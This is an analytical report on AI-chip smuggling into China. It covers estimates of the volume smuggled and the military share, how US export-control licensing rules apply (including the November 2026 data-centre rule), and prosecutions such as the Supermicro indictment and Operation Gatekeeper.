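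Epoch AI's total already includes a large allowance for undetected smuggling, which would cover some of the 240,000 chips even if all of them entered China. It would be wrong to add them to the list of known chips and divide by the 25% detection rate again, because finding them would also raise that rate. The total would need to rise only if the network had smuggled more chips than the allowance could plausibly include.

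In October 2026, Nvidia called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The company was responding to Lava, an Israeli security firm that had identified 32 restricted B300 chips in China Telecom's network but could not tell where they were located. Those 32 chips would be a trivial number. Nvidia's description also roughly fits Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e when compared with global capacity, of which it is about 3%. The description does not fit China, where the same chips would be about a third of capacity.

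Grunewald wrote in November that smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power. The share calculated from ChinaTalk's medians is similar, at 52%, but Grunewald co-wrote the CNAS estimate that ChinaTalk used, so the agreement adds little evidence.

### How much went to the military

No researcher or government agency appears to have published an estimate of what share of smuggled chips went to China's armed forces. McFaul and Bresnick could not judge the scale of the PLA's use from its purchase requests, and prosecutors in the Supermicro case have not said how many chips reached the customers with alleged military ties.

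US officials would also struggle to find out. Grunewald and Fist note that Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what the Bureau of Industry and Security can investigate inside China.

Public records show far fewer chips than Epoch AI's total. C4ADS found at least 56 restricted chips in purchases by universities and research institutions between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. At Epoch AI's rate for 2025, smugglers would have brought in about 152,000 chips over the same six and a half months. The 56 chips are about 0.04% of that number.

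The military requests are small too. If each of WireScreen's 58 PLA records mentioning the H100 had led to a delivery of sixteen chips, the number that one PLA laboratory requested in 2025, the PLA would have received 928 chips. That is 0.2% of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025.

These ratios don't establish that the military gets well under 1% of smuggled chips, because Epoch AI scaled up its total to include chips nobody saw, while the counts from public notices include only chips a buyer chose to name. If the military hides more of its purchases than commercial companies do, the ratios will understate its share.

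The same records also include civilian buyers, old stock and unfilled requests, which bias the ratio in the opposite direction, so the military's actual share could be higher or lower than the ratio.

Commercial companies probably took most of the smuggled chips. They have the money and the need for thousands of accelerators at a time, and the large orders that reporters have traced to a buyer fit this pattern. One order, for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, came from an electrical appliance maker. But brokers are more likely to tell a journalist about an appliance maker than about a missile institute, so these cases are not a representative sample.

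Even a small share of the diverted chips could matter. One per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate is 6,600 H100e, more than twice the roughly 3,000 H100s needed to meet the US definition of a supercomputer. That is about 4,700 actual chips, enough to give about 290 laboratories sixteen each. They would fit in fewer than 150 ordinary server racks, so a site of that size could easily escape notice.

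Even a complete list of the chips' owners would not show how much computing the military gets from them. An internet company might use its smuggled servers for video recommendations most of the year and rent them to a defence contractor for a month. Its chips would count as civilian in a survey of owners, although they were used partly for military work.

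## Deciding whether a rule was broken

A Chinese user can hold a restricted chip lawfully, so an official who learns that a user has one still has to find out whether anyone broke a rule in getting it there. The rules apply to transactions, and the official has to judge each one by the rules in force on the day it took place. A transaction can be an export, a shipment from one foreign country to another (a "reexport") or a transfer to a new user within a country.

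### Seven questions about one rack

One example is the 72-chip GB300 rack that Chinese loan records place in Shanghai. Gigabyte said it had shipped its racks to Malaysia under an export licence, so this one made at least two journeys, first to Malaysia and then to China.

1. **What was the item?** The GB300 is a Blackwell chip, far above the 4,800 threshold, so the strictest chip controls apply. For a chip below the thresholds, the official would go straight to the questions about the user and the use.
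2. **When did it move?** Blackwell chips came out after the October 2023 rule, so there was never a time when Nvidia could sell them freely in China. The date matters more for the journey into Malaysia, because the United States tightened its rules for that country in November 2026.
3. **Where did it go?** Malaysia and China have different licence requirements, so the official needs a date and a destination for each journey.
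4. **Who received it?** The Malaysian buyer may have had a Chinese parent company, and the owner of the Shanghai site may be on the Entity List. Either would bring in further restrictions.
5. **What was it for?** Sending the rack to Shanghai needed a licence even if the owner only wanted to recommend videos. A military use or a supercomputer would add further breaches.
6. **What did the licence allow?** A licence for delivery to Malaysia does not authorise somebody to send the rack on to China. It also matters which government issued it, because Taiwan has export controls of its own.
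7. **What did the seller know?** Gigabyte may have believed that the rack would stay in Malaysia. Some rules apply only to a seller who knew otherwise, and a criminal charge needs proof of intent.

If the loan records are accurate and nobody had a licence to send the rack from Malaysia to Shanghai, whoever sent it very probably broke US law. The same facts are weak evidence against Gigabyte. To accuse the company, an official would need to show that it misdescribed the buyer or knew where the rack was going.

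### Chinese-owned companies outside China

It is harder to determine who received the chip when a Chinese company buys it for its own data centre in, say, Malaysia. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

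The confusion began when BIS moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Because the new requirement also covered Chinese-owned companies, BIS took the most powerful chips out of the 2023 provision, section 744.23, and put them under the new requirement in section 742.6. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. By then, the older requirement was part of the text that BIS had said it would not enforce.

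The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not clear this up for a year. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, it described its 2025 announcement as covering only the AI Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements". The requirement for Chinese-owned companies predated that rule, so it still applied.

| Date of sale | Selling an H100 to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia |
|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | No licence requirement based on the owner's headquarters |
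| November 2023 to January 2025 | Licence needed if the seller knew about the Chinese headquarters |
| January to May 2025 | Requirement moved into the AI Diffusion Rule |
| May 2025 to May 2026 | Licence still needed, according to BIS, but exporters were unsure |
| From 31 May 2026 | Licence needed, as BIS had now stated explicitly |
| From 19 November 2026 | Licence needed for Malaysia whoever owns the buyer, unless it is American |

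Officials disagree about whether there was ever a gap. A BIS spokesperson said the requirements had "been in place since 2023" (Tolomia, 2026). But according to press reports in June 2026, other Trump administration officials worried that a loophole had let Chinese firms buy Blackwells abroad. The text always required a licence, because BIS did not formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule until November 2026, and promising not to enforce a regulation does not repeal it. But a company that read the 2025 announcement and found the requirement inside the abandoned rule could reasonably have thought that BIS had dropped the requirement. That would be a good argument for leniency over a sale in late 2025, but a poor one if the seller had hidden the buyer's Chinese parent, which a seller who thought the deal was lawful had no need to do.

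According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that BIS had not completed the notifications needed to put the non-enforcement policy it announced in 2025 into effect. The firm thinks this makes no practical difference to exporters.

Lawyers also disagree about what the seller must have known. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* points out that section 742.6, unlike the 2023 provision, does not mention knowledge. On that reading, a server maker that sells to a Singapore company with a hidden Chinese parent has broken the rule even if it was deceived. But Baker McKenzie says the position after May 2025 is effectively a return to the 2023 requirement, under which the deceived seller would not have broken the rule. The guidance supports Hogan Lovells' reading,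 since it places the requirement in section 742.6. A careful exporter would assume the stricter reading and investigate the buyer's ownership.

That investigation can be difficult because BIS has not settled whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent company", as Baker McKenzie notes. The guidance uses the phrase in both the singular and the plural. Suppose a Chinese group and a Singaporean investor each own half of a cloud company. The company needs a licence for its chips if it can have two ultimate parents, but if it can have only one, somebody has to decide which owner is the ultimate parent.

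### Why data centres could keep their chips

The May 2026 guidance implied that some data centres were already running chips that their suppliers should not have sold them. The operators could also have been in breach, because General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids anyone to use, store, service or sell an item while knowing that its supply broke the rules. An operator that realised from the guidance that its own purchase was affected might have had to shut down its servers the same day.

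BIS prevented this by adding that, "until further notice", "bona fide operators" of data centres who otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips. It gave no reason. Hogan Lovells infers that BIS did not want to disrupt existing data centres. This is plausible, since a shutdown would also have harmed the operators' other customers and punished operators for confusion that BIS had helped to create.

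The relief is narrow. BIS did not define "bona fide operator" and can withdraw the relief at any time, and the relief does not cover the original seller. So if an investigator had found B200s in a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia in July 2026, the operator might have been entitled to run them even if the supplier had broken the law.

### Renting computing time

Remote access raises a different problem because the customer never receives a chip. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and it took the same view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS did not count it as an export when a customer logged in to a distant machine and received the results of a calculation. The EAR did apply if the customer could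 download controlled software or received controlled technical information.

One important limit came in a May 2025 policy statement, in which BIS warned that a licence could be needed when an exporter, or an American providing support, knew that the computing would train an AI model for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. That covers much less than all work for the PLA, and it depends on knowledge that a cloud company may not have.

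Three cases show how much the answer depends on where the computer is and how its owner got it.

The PLA's logistics force signed a contract worth 20 million yuan for GPU hours with Paratera, a Beijing company that sells computing time. Northwestern Polytechnical University's rental of eight H200s, at about 7,900 yuan per chip per month, gives a sense of scale:

- Chip-months: 20,000,000 ÷ 7,900 = about 2,530.
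- Chips for a full year: 2,530 ÷ 12 = about 210.

The same money would buy more chips if they were older or slower. The purchase is much bigger than most of the PLA's requests for hardware, but buying the time probably did not break a US rule by itself. If Paratera's chips were A100s imported before the ban, the 2009 opinion suggests that renting them out was not an export or a transfer. If they were smuggled, the breach happened when somebody brought them into China, though General Prohibition Ten also covers anyone who knowingly used them afterwards. H200s licensed in 2026 would be a clearer case of a breach, because the licence terms exclude military users. Chinese-made GPUs would probably raise no issue under the chip rules. An official would therefore start by asking Paratera's suppliers which chips it had and when they arrived.

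In July 2024 a PLA buyer asked for 10 million core hours of computing time. Core hours normally measure the use of ordinary processors, so the request may have had nothing to do with AI chips. The LineShine supercomputer, which has about 13.8 million cores, could supply that amount in only 44 minutes, although its cores are not equivalent to those of other machines. If a blacklisted supercomputing centre supplied the time, somebody may have broken the Entity List rules earlier by selling it American parts, but the request for computing time is not evidence of such a sale.

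Chinese universities with military links have also allegedly held accounts on American research supercomputers. Of the three cases, this is one of the hardest to fit under the export rules, because the machines never left the United States and, under the 2009 opinion, computing time is outside the EAR even when the user is on the Entity List. A breach would require something more, such as the release of controlled software or an American knowingly supporting a weapons programme. An account shows only that somebody had permission to log in. But the American operators normally keep records of who ran which program and for how long, so the government could check this allegation much more easily than one about a data centre in China.

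### The November 2026 rule on data centres

BIS announced a new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. As an interim final rule, it applied before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

The new section 744.24 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in D:5 countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), summed across all the chips.

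| Chip | TPP of each chip | Number of chips that reaches 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | About 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 330 |

So a data centre can rent roughly 95 servers of eight H100s to Chinese companies before it needs a licence. On the assumptions used earlier, training DeepSeek's V4-Pro would take about 14 months on 760 chips as fast as the H100, compared with five months on 2,048 chips. The rule would slow a Chinese developer that depends on one foreign data centre, but the developer could still train such a model.

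The threshold is far too high to affect most of the military purchases that researchers have found. The sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in 2025 are about 2% of it. If the chips were abroad, even the Paratera contract would stay below the threshold when spread over a year at H200 prices. The same money spent on 760 H200s for about 100 days would reach it, because the threshold applies to capacity, not total hours.

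BIS anticipated that operators might split a large cluster between several buildings, so it counts the combined capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators and use them to run finished models or separate experiments. Training one large model across all the sites would be harder, and the fast links this required might make the sites count as linked.

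The rule also covers changes of use. Suppose a Thai operator buys 2,000 H200s to serve local banks, loses the contract and rents the chips to a Chinese AI company. The original export may have been lawful, but the operator now needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in that export. Without this provision, a seller and an operator could avoid the licence requirement by declaring a harmless first customer and replacing it a month later.

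Bureau of Industry and Security officials attached the rule's requirement to exports, reexports and transfers of the chips, with rental as the use that triggers it. Some press summaries instead describe the rule as treating remote access itself as an export. The difference matters for American research supercomputers because the new control concerns overseas data centres and seems to leave access to machines inside the United States unchanged.

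BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, which creates an odd difference between renting and owning chips. If a Chinese company wants to use 5,000 B200s in a Malaysian company's data centre, BIS will consider the application on its merits, but there is a presumption of denial if it wants to own the same chips in the same building. The difference can be defended on the grounds that a foreign operator can cut off a customer who rents chips but has no such control over one who owns them, though this offers little protection if the operator is willing to break the rules.

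### The deadline and the exemption for recommender systems

Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An operator that continues without one will "face future export restrictions". A Chinese company's use of a large cluster in Malaysia in December 2026 therefore does not by itself show a breach of the new control, because the operator may still be within its 90 days.

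The 90-day deadline applies to existing data centres, which can be in any country. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly says that the 90 days apply to companies with pending chip sales and that the data-centre control covers sites in embargoed countries.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, don't need a licence under section 744.24. BIS reasoned that they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, whose businesses depend on recommendations.

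It is also difficult to police, because the same accelerators can rank videos and train a language model on the same day. To check the claim, an official needs records of what ran on the machines, or at least of who controlled them. A contract that describes the work as "recommendation" is only the customer's own account, much like a buyer's declaration that chips are for civilian use.

### Licences for five more countries

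The rule's other main control depends on the destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to five countries that BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion": Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary can add other countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the shipments are reported. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) specifies that the reports are monthly.

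This removes one of the most difficult steps for an official. When Megaspeed imported 17,544 GB300s into Malaysia in November 2025, whether the sale needed a licence depended largely on who ultimately owned the company. A similar import a year later would need a licence unless the owner was American. The official could ask for the licence before investigating the shareholders. Ownership would still affect whether BIS approved the application.

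Enforcement partly depends on governments that may not want to help, such as Singapore's. BIS has threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and stricter licensing, and has threatened to blacklist foreign companies.

The rule also makes it harder for a chip designer in China, or in another country subject to the licence requirement, to have advanced chips made abroad. BIS already presumed that such chips were restricted AI accelerators unless the manufacturer could show otherwise, and the rule leaves fewer ways to do so. This helps prevent buyers who cannot get Nvidia's chips from evading the controls by ordering similar ones from a foreign factory.

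### First reactions

On the day BIS announced the rule, Representative Moolenaar called it an important step and said China had exploited such loopholes "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

BIS (2026) said that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department wrote the rule and that it issued the rule on their instructions. This surprised people who follow export controls. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS may have wanted to give due credit or to distance itself from the text. Its staff now have to interpret and enforce wording that other officials chose.

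Morrison Foerster objects to BIS's statements in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that had served Chinese customers remotely. The firm calls these statements "significant but contestable". The new rule can change what operators must do from November 2026, but it is much less persuasive as evidence of what the old rules meant. An operator accused over a rental in 2024 could cite BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014 in its defence.

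The commercial effects seem to have been quick. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Nvidia had its partners stop shipping AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and that banks suspended lending connected with the trade. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled. This figure may overstate the lost business, because delayed contracts may still go ahead once a licence arrives. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models inside China and run them in foreign data centres. If so, the rule could increase demand for both smuggled and Chinese chips.

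The same firm says, based on its data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. That is well above Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents but within its range. The two figures may cover different chips or years.

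### Licensed H200 sales

Before calling an H200 that entered China in 2026 diverted, the official has to read any licence that covered it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, sets out what an exporter must do to have an application for China considered case by case:

- **Performance.** Each chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory that moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second.
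- **American supply.** The sales must not delay orders from customers in the United States, and shipments to China and Macau can total at most half of what the maker has shipped to American customers.
- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory must test the chips in the United States before they leave.
- **Customer checks.** The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. The application must list remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
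- **End use.** The exporter must certify that the sale does not break the controls on military and other prohibited users.

These conditions are a more reliable check on the chip than on the buyer. A laboratory can measure an H200's speed, though it may test only a sample of each batch. To find out who logs in to the server six months later, BIS depends on what the exporter and the buyer report and on its own checks. It says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications.

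The easier policy covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. An H200 sent to China from a warehouse in Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial, as does one for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. But according to James, most of the H200s licensed for ByteDance and Tencent had to stay outside the mainland. If that is right, either BIS made an exception for the two companies or it had relaxed the policy by the time it approved their licences.

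One approval reportedly went to a buyer whose office appeared to be vacant. That is a reason to review the application again, but it does not show that a rule was broken, because the servers and staff may be elsewhere, as with Megaspeed's head office. The address of the site receiving the chips is more useful, because the exporter has to describe that site's security measures. An official could visit the site, compare the serial numbers with the shipping records and ask for the list of remote users.

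If the chips were there and the approved customers were using them, the exporter would have complied, even if the office looked strange. If the site was empty too, the official would have to find out whether the chips had moved to someone else or had never arrived, and whether anyone had lied in the application. An exporter that had described the buyer honestly might have done nothing wrong. In that case the government would be at fault for approving a buyer it had not checked properly. The Information's report that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 exports faster makes such a mistake more plausible but does not show that one happened here.

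## Investigating and prosecuting diversion

Even when a restricted chip has clearly reached China without a licence, the US government must work out who sent it, gather evidence that a court will accept and catch the people responsible. To win a criminal conviction, it must also prove what they knew.

### Who investigates and what they can compel

BIS has special agents who investigate crimes and can make arrests. They often work with the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), which investigates smuggling across US borders. Justice Department prosecutors decide whether to bring criminal charges.

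Inside the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the law that authorizes the EAR, lets BIS subpoena records and testimony, inspect goods and detain shipments. A grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears prosecutors' evidence in secret, can also issue subpoenas. Agents normally need a warrant from a judge to search a phone or an office. Abroad, investigators mostly depend on foreign governments and on companies that want to keep doing business with Americans.

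Exporters also create evidence when they file export declarations. They must file one electronically for any shipment worth $2,500 or more, and for shipments of any value that need a licence. Knowingly filing a false declaration is a separate crime. A smuggler who declares a GPU as an "adapter" may get it past customs, but the declaration is a dated record of the false statement.

### One investigation, from tip to complaint

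In *Criminal Complaint* (2025), BIS special agent Tyler Fox described under oath how agents built a case against Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company whose parent company is in Beijing.

1. On 10 May 2025, agents received information that pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse were bound for China.
2. Two days later, agents went to the warehouse, one of them undercover. They saw people replacing Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", apparently a fake company.
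3. BIS detained the GPUs and moved them to a government-controlled site. The intended recipient thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and one of the alleged conspirators offered $1 million to get them back, provided that somebody inspected them first.
4. Six inspectors came about two weeks later. At least four of them worked for Yuan's company.
5. Agents approached another employee of the company, who agreed to provide information.
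6. On 28 November, Fox swore the complaint before a magistrate judge in Houston.

The tip led agents to the GPUs. BIS then held the pallets and waited to see who would ask for them, which produced most of the evidence about the people involved. This worked only because the GPUs were still in New Jersey. If the tip had come a month later, agents might have found only an empty warehouse and some shipping records.

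A complaint is an early stage of a case, and news reports often blur the stages together.

| Stage | Who decides | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A magistrate judge | An agent's sworn account gives probable cause for the charge |
| Indictment | A grand jury | Prosecutors have shown probable cause, usually without hearing from the defence |
| Superseding indictment | A grand jury | A new version replaces the old one, often with more defendants or charges |
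| Guilty plea | The defendant and a judge | The defendant admits the crime |
| Verdict | Normally a jury | Prosecutors have proved the charge beyond reasonable doubt, or failed to |
| Settlement with BIS | BIS and the company | The company accepts a civil penalty, sometimes with admissions |

### Civil penalties and criminal charges

BIS can bring a civil case without the Justice Department. It only has to show that a violation more likely than not occurred, and for many violations it doesn't have to show that the seller acted knowingly. ECRA sets the maximum civil fine for each violation at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An unlicensed sale of servers worth $510 million could therefore bring a fine of more than $1 billion. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which may hurt the company more than a fine.

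BIS tends to act alone when a company has broken a rule but little evidence shows criminal intent. In 2023, for instance, the American disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million over sales to Huawei. When the evidence points to deliberate evasion, BIS can refer the case to the Justice Department, because only a criminal court can send anyone to prison.

| Offence | Longest prison term |
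|---|---|
| Wilfully violating ECRA, or conspiring to | 20 years |
| Smuggling goods out of the United States | 10 years |
| Conspiring to smuggle, or to defraud the United States | 5 years for each |
| Knowingly filing false export information | 5 years |

Conspiring to violate ECRA carries the same maximum penalty as violating it, so prosecutors lose little by charging conspiracy instead of the shipment itself. Judges usually impose much less than the maximum.

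### Proving what somebody knew

The EAR define knowledge broadly. It includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer it when a person deliberately avoids finding out. A criminal charge under ECRA requires more. The defendant must have acted "willfully", which courts generally take to mean that he knew his conduct was unlawful, though he need not have known which regulation it broke. A warehouse worker who repacks servers without knowing about the export rules is not guilty, but a manager who tells him to hide the destination may well be.

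This is why prosecutors write so much about concealment. An honest exporter would have no reason to hide where the goods were going or lie about the customer. According to Fox, a contact at the logistics network buying the GPUs told Yuan to make sure the inspectors didn't say the goods were going to China, and Yuan agreed. He also allegedly discussed what false story to tell BIS about the customer.

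Other evidence is more ambiguous. When a conspirator told one of Yuan's employees to put fake labels on a second batch of GPUs, Yuan told the employee not to. The employee told agents that Yuan was worried the labels would look suspicious, but a defence lawyer could present the instruction as a refusal to deceive anyone. A jury's interpretation would depend on whether it believes the employee.

Prosecutors can also prove a conspiracy without showing that the chips left the country. Yuan allegedly joined the conspiracy in this case around 21 May 2025, after BIS had apparently detained the New Jersey pallets. In a separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice charged three people in March 2026 over attempts to buy servers in the name of Thai companies. A purchase of 600 servers fell through after the chipmaker tried and failed to verify the Thai end user. One defendant then signed a certificate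 naming a second Thai company as the user of another 500 servers, and that deal also failed. Cases like this will appear in any list of smuggling prosecutions, but they are not evidence of how many chips reached China.

### The Supermicro indictment

The largest case is *United States v. Liaw* (No. 26 Cr. 100), in the federal court in Manhattan. The court unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. The indictment charged Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw, who was then on the company's board; Steven Chang, of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

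The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, order the servers as if for itself. Prosecutors say many of the servers went from the United States to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, though nobody had a licence for this.

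Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that $510 million worth went to China, but this figure covers only servers assembled in the United States and diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. It is therefore a minimum for those few weeks, and prosecutors do not specify in the indictment how much of the rest went to China. A jury can convict the defendants of conspiracy without agreeing on a total.

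The number of servers is uncertain too. At $300,000 each, roughly the price in the Sharetronic invoices, $510 million would buy 1,700. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", which would match that total only if each had cost more than half a million dollars.

Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious well before the charges. They put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it seem that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its orders.

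Prosecutors say the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses to show auditors in August 2025, and reused some for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, using a hair dryer to help move serial-number stickers. If each replica stood in for one missing server, 2,000 of them would account for about $600 million worth of servers, more than the $510 million. But prosecutors have not published an exact count, and a replica may have stood in for different servers at different inspections.

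Each kind of evidence supports a different part of the case.

| Evidence that prosecutors cite | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|
| Purchase orders and payments through New York banks | The sales took place, and a Manhattan court can hear the case |
| Encrypted messages about quantities and delivery sites in China | The defendants knew where the servers were going |
| False leases and end-user documents | They deceived Supermicro's compliance staff |
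| Camera footage and photographs of replicas | Somebody was hiding the fact that the real servers had gone |
| The absence of any export licence | Sending the servers to China was unlawful |

The messages are the most important evidence because they link the defendants to the destination. The footage shows only Sun and one other broker, and Liaw could deny knowing what they did in a warehouse.

The superseding indictment of 8 December 2026 added the Chinese executive Sam Shao and alleged sales for Megaspeed, and it strengthens the evidence of what Liaw knew. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in about late February 2025, and that Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. When Liaw then asked Sun to order through the Japanese front company,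 he allegedly texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If genuine, the text is hard to explain innocently, but on its own it proves only that Liaw got round his employer's controls. Prosecutors still have to show he knew the servers would go on to China.

### The defendants' and the company's answers

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. A jury cannot treat his plea as proof against Liaw. But Sun allegedly dealt with both Liaw and the warehouse, so his testimony could provide the evidence missing from the camera footage.

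Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). His trial was due in November. In June his lawyer revealed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena and argued that the company's response might contain material for the defence. The court moved the trial to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026). Evidence that other managers knew about the sales would weaken the claim that Liaw deceived the company, though it would not make the exports lawful.

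The U.S. Department of Justice said in December 2026 that Chang and Shao were fugitives. One man has admitted guilt in their case, the biggest chip-smuggling case so far, but no jury has heard the evidence.

Supermicro says it was deceived. On the day of the charges, its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) said that the company was not a defendant, that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating. DIGITIMES's *美超微回應AI伺服器轉運案 強調早已禁止與Megaspeed交易* (2026) reports that after the December indictment, Supermicro added that it had long since banned dealings with Megaspeed. Such a ban is consistent with the prosecutors' account of a compliance hold, but it does not rebut the allegation that the orders then came in through another company.

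Supermicro's independent directors also ran an inquiry, which ended in August 2026. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the inquiry found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who had already left. The company published few details but said it had disciplined or dismissed staff in sales, technical support and business development. An earlier inquiry, in 2024, examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of attempts to evade the controls, at a time when prosecutors say the scheme was running. An internal inquiry that clears the company is therefore weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

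Under US law, a company can be criminally liable for what employees do as part of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, even if they break company policy. These sales brought Supermicro billions of dollars. But prosecutors have discretion over whether to charge the company, and they describe its compliance staff as people the defendants tricked. The subpoena shows that prosecutors wanted the company's records, not that they plan to charge it.

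### Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper

The New Jersey warehouse case was part of a wider investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, which has produced convictions. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The U.S. Department of Justice said that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025.

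The $160 million total includes attempted exports, so some of the chips may never have left the country. CyberScoop, however, describes the full amount as sales to Chinese businesses.

Financial and shipping records seem to have been the main evidence. FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* reports that Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in transfers from China. Fox's affidavit describes an unnamed Houston company whose goods and dates match Hao Global's. It bought at least $60 million worth of GPUs from one American supplier and received at least $1.5 million directly from the Hong Kong logistics firm behind the New Jersey pallets. Shipping records showed GPUs from that supplier going through Singapore and Malaysia to China. This evidence follows the chips more completely than procurement notices or trade data do,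 but only as far as the Chinese border.

Hsu faced up to ten years in prison for smuggling and five for the export charge, and he agreed to cooperate with the authorities, according to Covering Katy News. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

The cases against the related defendants were at a much earlier stage. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) reported in December that Yuan and Fanyue "Tom" Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, had been arrested. Yuan was charged with conspiring to violate ECRA, and Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods. Hsu's plea does not establish that either is guilty, although headlines about the operation tend to group all three together.

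### The October 2026 arrest

On 1 October 2026, officers arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, on a three-count indictment. The U.S. Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to get servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

An FBI official went further, saying that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". That would be a more specific buyer than in most chip cases, but the phrase could mean anything from a ministry or a state university to a military unit. The Defense Department's criminal investigators helped announce the arrest. Their involvement might reflect a military connection but is not evidence of one, because they also investigate other threats to American defence technology. The case has so far produced only an indictment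 and an arrest, and the $300 million figure is an allegation.

### Cadence and the named military buyer

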